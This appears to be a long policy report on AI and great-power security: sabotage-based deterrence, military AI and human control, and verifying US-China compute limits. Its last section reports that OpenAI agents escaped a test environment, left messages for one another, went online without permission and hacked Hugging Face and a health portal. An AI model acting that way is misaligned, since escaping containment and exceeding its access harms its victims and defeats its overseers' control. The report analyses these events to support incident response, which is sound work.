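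### Could a rival see the danger in time?

A state has to recognise a dangerous AI project before it can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can achieve the same results with less hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 for this reason. Many companies in several countries do relevant work, which also stretches intelligence services. Spying can raise tension too, because access that reveals a rival's progress also allows a state to steal its methods.

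A state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that a bid for dominance had begun. False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 20 suspicious sites is dangerous, and analysts flag 90% of the dangerous sites but also 10% of the harmless ones. A flagged site then has only a 32% chance of being dangerous. A second, equally reliable sign would raise that to 81%, but only if the same error or deception could not have produced both signs.

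David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this takes months to years, and that if it happened faster, inspections could support earlier limits with a wider margin. They may well be right, since companies have automated research gradually so far. But the projections concern something that has never happened, and a government needs time to both collect and debate the evidence.

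Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Poor visibility would cause fear either way, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects makes a false alarm more dangerous, because officials will have attack plans ready and may feel obliged to use them. MAIM is therefore safer after inspections begin than before, when states would rely on it most.

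### Red lines and believable threats

AI capability grows in small steps, which are harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances so gradually that its rival never finds the right moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja draw a specific red line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human direction. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test where the line is.

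The comparison with the grid is imperfect because everyone can see a national blackout, but only a company's own staff can tell whether people direct 10% of its research or none. A foreign state would have to infer this from spying, and its rival might not know that it had reached a conclusion.

The threats also have to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore consider an attack to prevent American dominance more dangerous than the dominance itself. A missile strike would be even riskier. China built its missiles that can reach the continental US mainly to carry nuclear warheads, and American radar operators could not tell from a missile's flight path that it was carrying conventional explosives to a data centre.

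Analysts at RAND doubt that even a credible threat would deter a determined state, because giving up the project voluntarily would leave the state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are still useful because the rival would have to spend money on defences, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. The first two effects are plausible, but the third is ambiguous because a state that feared an unjustified attack would also fortify its sites.

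Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that governments would regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Iran's strikes have since weakened that argument only slightly, because Iran was already at war and the data centres it hit were not on the territory of a nuclear power.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a project if the developer could hide its computing or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They also expect that defending sites, staff and chip supplies against sabotage would slow a developer down.

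If the $20 billion run on H100 chips were spread over five sites and an attacker destroyed one of them on day 90, the run would finish only about eight days late. If the attacker destroyed four, it would finish about four months late. Delaney counts attacks as MAIM only if they delay American AI development by at least six months, so an attacker would probably have to destroy all five sites. Even then, the developer could move the work to chips that normally serve customers if a copy of the unfinished model survived.

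Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor suggests that a strike can backfire in the longer term. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein then expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme that was harder to find. A strike on a visible AI cluster might likewise lead a government to continue its AI work at smaller, hidden sites run by the army, and leave it with little interest in foreign inspections.

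Delaney estimates the probability that MAIM will slow AI development by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then take effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The result is about 25%, but it would be 12.5% with 50% for each step and 51% with 80%. The estimate is most useful for showing where people disagree.

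The MAIM proposal describes a real temptation for states to sabotage rivals' AI projects, and governments should plan for it. On balance, though, the critics' case against relying on MAIM to keep the peace is stronger than the case for it. The regular communication and inspection it includes are worth having even if no state ever sabotages another's project.

### What the CNAS report recommends

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report that many readers know only from alarming headlines. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry on an OECD website, presents strikes as the report's proposal. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published by China's state-run Global Times, compares such talk to terrorism and points out that the United States and China both have nuclear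 weapons.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to explore at what point, and how, Washington might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. This is the closest any of its nine recommendations comes to calling for the bombing of Chinese data centres. The report also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, tracking important inputs and performance thresholds, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China.

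The headlines come from a part of the report that discusses possible responses, including sabotage and cyberattacks. Jacob Stokes of CNAS says bombing would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk" of the options, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios in which Washington might try to disrupt a Chinese project, Azernews reported in *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. The report thus treats an attack as something to study and possibly prepare for, but does not recommend one.

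Parts of the report weaken the case for a strike. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. In Powell's terms, the other state's later chances might not fall much. CNAS also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem bent on a race to superintelligence, so the United States might attack to stop an effort that China was not making.

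An exercise like the one CNAS proposes is sensible if it includes China's likely response and the option of doing nothing. Planners who study only the attack may underestimate its consequences. Officials should also expect Chinese planners to read public American discussions of bombing China's data centres and to prepare for such an attack.

### AI in weapons and command

AI can make a war more likely or more destructive even if neither side is trying to stop the other's research. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and officers flooded with data may rely too heavily on a system's advice. An enemy might trick the system with false information. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might automate part of its nuclear response, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system.

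In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Xi and President Trump reached an understanding in Shenzhen on keeping people involved in military decisions. How much any such understanding achieves depends on what counts as involvement. An officer who approves 60 targets an hour has a minute for each, which may be too little time to notice a mistake. Foreign observers also cannot see whether a weapon's software waits for the officer's approval.

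The understanding is still useful because it gives military officials on each side a reason to ask the other how its procedures work. A practical next step would be to agree on a few decisions that always need a named commander, such as whether to attack early-warning satellites or nuclear command centres. Such attacks could make the other side think a nuclear strike was coming.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The countries that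 most need to accept limits are therefore among the least willing to be bound by them, and armies will probably field many more autonomous weapons before any rules take effect.

Some limits on American military AI depend on contracts. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, arguing among other things that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using its products in Pentagon work, and Anthropic sued.

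The Pentagon reasonably objected to letting a private supplier decide how an elected government may fight. But its demand would have left the law as the only limit, and American law does not clearly ban fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's terms are also an unreliable safeguard. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so the military did not have to change its policy to find another supplier. Congress could settle the question better by specifying which uses of force require a human decision and how the Pentagon must test the systems involved.

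### Mistaking an accident or a test for an attack

In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before it became clear that the rocket carried scientific instruments. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

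AI development could cause similar confusion. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company with American offices. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether this was a runaway test or an American cyberattack. The methods might have looked much the same either way. OpenAI could have offered its internal records as evidence, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to trust them in the first hours.

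Ordinary breakdowns are another source of false alarms. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 3.4 million would have one about every minute. Engineers expect such faults and design the system to recover from them. But when rivals openly threaten covert sabotage, an unusually bad week could look like the start of an attack, and a government that had promised to retaliate might do so because of a software error.

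Advance notice of large tests and a direct channel for reporting incidents would help prevent such mistakes. As in 1995, the message has to reach the people watching the screens. It also has to be believable, so states should start exchanging routine notices in calm periods, when each side can learn how accurate the other's are.

### What defence ministries, intelligence services and diplomats need ready

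A defence ministry needs options that a leader can understand in an hour. For each one, planners should estimate how long it would delay the rival, how many people it might kill, how the rival would probably respond and whether it could be reversed. They should also name the person who can authorise it. CAIS AF, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, wants the United States to develop cyberattack tools to deter risky foreign AI projects. But spies or hackers usually have to get into the target system well in advance, and a rival that finds them there may think an attack has begun.

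Exercises can expose such problems cheaply. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series run by RAND in which participants work through an acute AI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. Ministries should run their own versions, with officials playing the roles they would hold in a real crisis. They also need to test the AI tools in their command systems against false data and practise making decisions without the tools.

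Intelligence services should keep a standing estimate of each rival's AI capability, so that they don't have to produce their first one during a crisis. AI Frontiers suggests tracking algorithms, data efficiency, researchers and energy as well as chips and buildings. The estimate should state how confident the analysts are, and a separate team should argue for the most innocent explanation of any alarming evidence. It should also cover what the rival's leaders believe about their own prospects, because leaders who expect to recover their position are much less likely to gamble on war than leaders who think they are losing their last chance.

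Diplomats need to know what they can offer a frightened rival and what they can threaten. They should have explanations of the country's largest AI projects prepared in advance, a short list of foreign activities that would cause serious alarm, and a way to reach the right counterpart at any hour. Allies need the same information, since a strike could come from a country other than the main competitor. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

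The most valuable offer the stronger state could make would be a limit on itself that its rival can check. In the example based on Powell's work, peace becomes possible when the weaker state can expect its later chance of winning to stay above 0.2. A promise alone cannot create that expectation, because it is least reliable when the state that made it is strongest. A slower training schedule or shared access to a new model could create it, if the rival could verify that the limit was holding.

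## Agreeing limits with a rival state and checking that they are kept

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk regularly about AI risks, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on how it develops AI. Negotiators who wanted such a limit would have to agree on what it covers, how each side checks the other, how to respond to cheating and when the limit ends. Checking is technically the hardest part. Inspectors could probably tell whether a known data centre was obeying the rules, though their checks would expose some of its owner's secrets. They have no reliable way to find a small hidden data centre.

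### What to limit

Most proposals limit training compute because it is a single number and the largest runs need many chips. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models trained under a fixed compute limit would keep improving as algorithms and training data got better.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one of the strictest proposed treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million on rented H100 chips, so the ban would affect companies far from the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because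 nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and because better algorithms will let developers do more with 10^24 FLOP by the time a treaty takes effect.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Someone who kept to the limit could therefore do small unapproved runs, but a large one would take too long to be useful.

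Because algorithms matter too, Scher and colleagues would ban research that moves towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a few people can develop an important idea with little equipment. Inspectors would have to read unpublished work, and scientists would reasonably worry about how broadly officials would interpret the ban.

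To enforce a limit on capability, each country would have to let foreign testers examine its unreleased models, and the testers could still miss abilities that a model hid. A more practical treaty would set binding limits on chips and training compute, and use capability tests to decide when those limits need to change.

### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the checks in eight proposed agreements. They found that the proposals focus on chips already under supervision and pay less attention to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They also argue that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as developers need less compute to build something dangerous.

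Public records of frontier AI chips are far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Intelligence agencies and compulsory declarations would fill many of the gaps, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

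Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only three days to reach MIRI's threshold of 10^24. Satellite images would therefore be useful for enforcing a limit near California's threshold but of little use for enforcing MIRI's.

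New chips are much easier to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the location and owner of random samples from manufacture to destruction. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a remote check that could help in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An inspector sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which takes longer if the chip is further away than its owner claims.

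If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Chips missed in that search would matter less each year as they aged. But a state that planned to cheat could build up a secret stock during the negotiations, so chip registration should start before the talks.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors can live near a data centre, examine its equipment and install tamper-proof cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already combines inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. If inspectors could not be confident that a site was complying, MIRI's full draft (2025) would require its owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Known sites could therefore be supervised even while the subtler methods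 are immature, though shutting down the chips would be expensive for the owner.

Power meters seem to offer a less intrusive check, but they could miss a large amount of hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much computation a cheat could hide from someone reading the meter. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. Under the most favourable conditions for the inspector, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. On the cluster for the $20 billion run, even 5.9% would amount to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in four months, more than xAI used to train Grok 4.

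Records of the computation itself are more informative. A developer would declare each job and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the job and check whether they got the same weights. To catch undeclared jobs, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices, vetted by both countries, that log a random sample of the data passing between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. That record could show whether a developer's later account was complete, but inspectors would still have to work out whether the job broke the rules.

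Chips themselves can also provide evidence of how they are used. Nvidia's H100 has a secure area that hides code and data even from the chip's owner and could issue a digitally signed statement about a job. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. Belfield mentions a stronger device that would slow or stop a chip unless the other party kept renewing a digital licence. China would have good reason to fear that the United States could use an American-designed device of this kind to disable Chinese data centres in an unrelated dispute. Simple external devices that engineers from both countries can take apart are probably more acceptable.

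Interviews are most useful for finding banned research, which may leave little physical trace. A researcher may know that colleagues have moved to an unnamed project or that a company has stopped publishing on a subject. But governments can coach or threaten witnesses, and how well a treaty protects whistleblowers depends on the courts that enforce it.

| Check | What it can detect | What the rival learns | Readiness |
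|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Missing or undeclared chips | Total computing power and where it is, which would also help an attacker | New chips could be registered soon; no full count of existing chips |
| Inspections | Undeclared equipment and forbidden use | Site layout, security and possibly trade secrets | People and cameras could start now, with consent |
| Power monitoring | Large unexplained activity | How busy a site is | Meters exist but are weak evidence alone |
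| Workload records | False or missing declarations | Details of training methods, unless inspectors work in a sealed setting | Research and early trials |
| Devices on chips | Wrong location or unauthorised jobs | Little, if the device works as promised | Some security features exist; detailed job checks do not |
| Interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Names and knowledge of key staff | Could start now, with consent |

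Fear of exposing secrets has blocked inspections before. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar fears, and their governments also worry that inspectors may be spies.

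Some verification methods need years of work before an agreement could use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists those that need research to start early, and warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI. Governments can fund trials at their own data centres now without committing to a treaty.

### What to do about a breach

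A suspicious reading may come from faulty equipment, so an agreement should let countries ask questions and inspect at short notice before anyone retaliates. If the inspection confirms cheating, or the host country refuses it, the other countries could impose sanctions or stop chip deliveries. Finke mentions a stronger arrangement, in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Without such keys, a great power would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

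The remaining response is for the other country to restart its own development. This avoids the dangers of sabotage under MAIM, but it works only if the country finds out in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time it has when a follower is six months behind a leading country. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from or copying the leader).

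Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up in this many months:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13.3%, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 12 months too.

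Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The leader has that long to respond, minus any delay in restarting.

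### Why the pause stops being worth its cost

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival does not respond in time, the cheating country gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the rival ends its own pause and the cheating country gets only 1.0.

If the probability of timely detection is *d*, the expected value of cheating is *d* × 1.0 + (1 − *d*) × 3.2. Once *d* reaches 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying, so monitoring can deter cheating even when detection is far from certain.

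Suppose monitors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. The probability that they do so within a response window of *w* months is

*d* = 1 − exp(−*m* × *w*)

To reach a 32% chance, *m* must be 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. With a 12-month window, the monitoring needed costs 0.86. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

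| Case | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower six months behind but with equal compute | Never starts |
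| Equal rivals; a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals; a six-month advance is decisive | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable to both countries. The figure for cheaper monitoring is the latest point the model can cover. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a country that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

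An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies less on copying and would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, although halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement begin. When the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. The outcome then depends on how large a lead would be decisive, which nobody knows.

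### How much to trust the dates

Gan's general point is stronger than any of the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as examples, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes the rate of compute growth and, in most cases, a 12-month window for the follower to respond to a cheating leader.

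Small changes to these inputs can greatly change the result. The main example gives catastrophe a 40% chance if both countries race. When Gan instead used the risks implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, about 80% in a race, cooperation held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, even if its rival cheated, so its threat to restart would not be believable.

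The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in one of Gan's simulations, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader. The leader then restarts and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have gained little by cheating.

A cautious government might also refuse to rely on a 32% chance of detection, because a rival that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% with a 12-month window would require monitoring that costs each country 5.2 in Gan's units, more than three times its gain from the pause.

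The response window shrinks because both countries are assumed to keep adding chips, which negotiators could change. If the countries also froze the computing power they use for research, or put new chips in sites where inspectors could ensure they were used only to serve customers, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. This is a strong argument for limiting chips as well as training runs.

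### When to end or renew

Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover how one country can leave.

A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months before it preparing to race. The countries could instead wait for a council of experts to declare AI development safe, but a government might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much caution is justified. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the safety conditions for relaxing the limits.

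Countries would also want to be able to withdraw in an emergency, for example if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is short for a treaty, and members may still dispute whether a withdrawal is valid. The United Nations, for instance, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

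Gan's results support short agreements with an early review. In the main example, the response window is still 8.6 months after 12 months, so negotiators would have time to improve the monitoring, tighten the limit on chips or plan a joint restart.

### Three designs

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, which would set standards and inspect, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, and a Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny advanced chips to countries that did not meet those standards.

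| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10^24 FLOP; bans on some research | No frontier advances from 2035 to 2040 | No fixed ceiling; large runs must meet common standards |
| Members | Led by the United States and China, with all others to join | The United States and China | Probably US allies, at first without China |
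| Main checks | Chips kept in monitored sites; continuous inspection | Declared compute, chip counts, audited clusters, transparent research | Agency audits and a chip registry |
| Duration | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades | Five-year pause | Standing institutions |

MIRI's treaty would do the most to prevent superintelligence, but it sets its limits at the scale where hidden chips are hardest to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also say there is no political will for it yet, and propose building up to it in stages. They argue that a deal between only the United States and China would probably hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up.

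Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which is enough time to test inspections and fix weak ones. The pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips.

Belfield's plan would be the easiest to begin because the United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply of advanced chips, and a useful registry could start with reports from six companies. But in 2024 Belfield expected China to stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and Western fears of spying. An agreement without China could standardise inspections among allies but could not slow the race with China, which worries Washington most.

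A sensible order would be to register chips and practise inspections among allies, then invite China to observe or copy the trials, and negotiate a ceiling only after both sides have seen the checks work.

### Would a longer lead serve better?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Supporters can point out that these export controls do not depend on China's trust or consent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

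Gan's model gives this view some support. If the follower would otherwise take 12 months to catch up, slowing its own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, adds 1.5 months. Halving diffusion, for example by keeping research methods more secret, adds 2.9 months. The extra time would help whether or not the countries later reached an agreement. Gan does not estimate how hard either step would be, but the comparison suggests that preventing leaks deserves as much effort as restricting chips.

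A country with a long lead can also pause alone. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, depending on whether the first country to finish can make the other's AI programme safe.

| | The first to finish ends the danger | The other country's programme remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

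A lead is thus a good substitute for a short agreement only if the winner can protect everyone from the loser's AI, which is a very large assumption. If the winner can't, even a joint pause does little unless the follower also improves its safety research, and a rival trying to catch up has little reason to do that.

Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. They encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry, and both make a future chip count less reliable. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy while they try to build their own supply, although he thinks they are many years behind. Controls can also reduce what China expects to gain from cooperating. In Gan's model, if the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, cooperation lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

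The United States could instead offer China access to chips in return for keeping to agreed limits. Belfield notes that companies must keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so a supplier can reward good conduct with sales and later stop them. This works only if China believes the United States would relax its export controls. President Trump has said he would sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none, which leaves negotiators little to offer.

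On balance, the United States should keep the existing controls while it negotiates. The controls on chip-making machines are especially important to keep, because inspectors can track new chips only while few factories make them. But the United States should say which controls it would lift in return for which inspections. Tightening controls without such an offer gains a little time and makes a verified agreement less likely.

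### How far the US-China talks have got

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident.

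American officials limited the scope of the talks from the start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent set out a modest programme on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

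Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad. China objected, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The leaders reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance.

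The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change for Trump, who had said that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details about what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage.

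Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI and chip controls are harder to settle than farm trade. A realistic next step would be for each country to let the other's engineers try out monitoring equipment at one ordinary data centre. This wouldn't require either country to limit training or settle the dispute over chips.

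## Responding when an AI system causes an emergency

An AI system can break into another organisation's computers before its developer notices that it has left its test environment. OpenAI's internal models did this at least twice in mid-2026, when one entered an Australian government health portal and others attacked Hugging Face. Legal deadlines for reporting such incidents range from two to 15 days. But in both cases the longest delay came before OpenAI understood what its models had done, and a deadline might not have started until then.

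### Who acts at each step

| Step | Who acts | Authority at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer or victim | Each monitors its own systems |
| Report | Developer | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act |
| Assess | Developer, AI regulators, cybersecurity agencies | The European Commission can demand information and access to the model; CAISI needs the developer's consent |
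| Contain | Developer, cloud company, victim | Control of their own machines; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
| Warn others | Developer, cybersecurity agencies | Mostly voluntary |
| Investigate | Police, attorneys general, legislatures | Hacking laws and general investigative powers |
| Resume | Developer | Its own decision, unless a regulator or court intervenes |

The steps overlap, since a developer may have to cut a model's connections before finding out what went wrong. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers in the table apply only from 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face became public about two weeks before that date.

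Reports may also fail to reach the country that needs them. SB 53 lets California officials pass a report to state bodies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the state's new AI office share reports with "other governmental entities", which may include foreign governments.

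### The July attack on Hugging Face

In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant the team's observations were. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were online again, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

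Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and by the 21st it had notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement.

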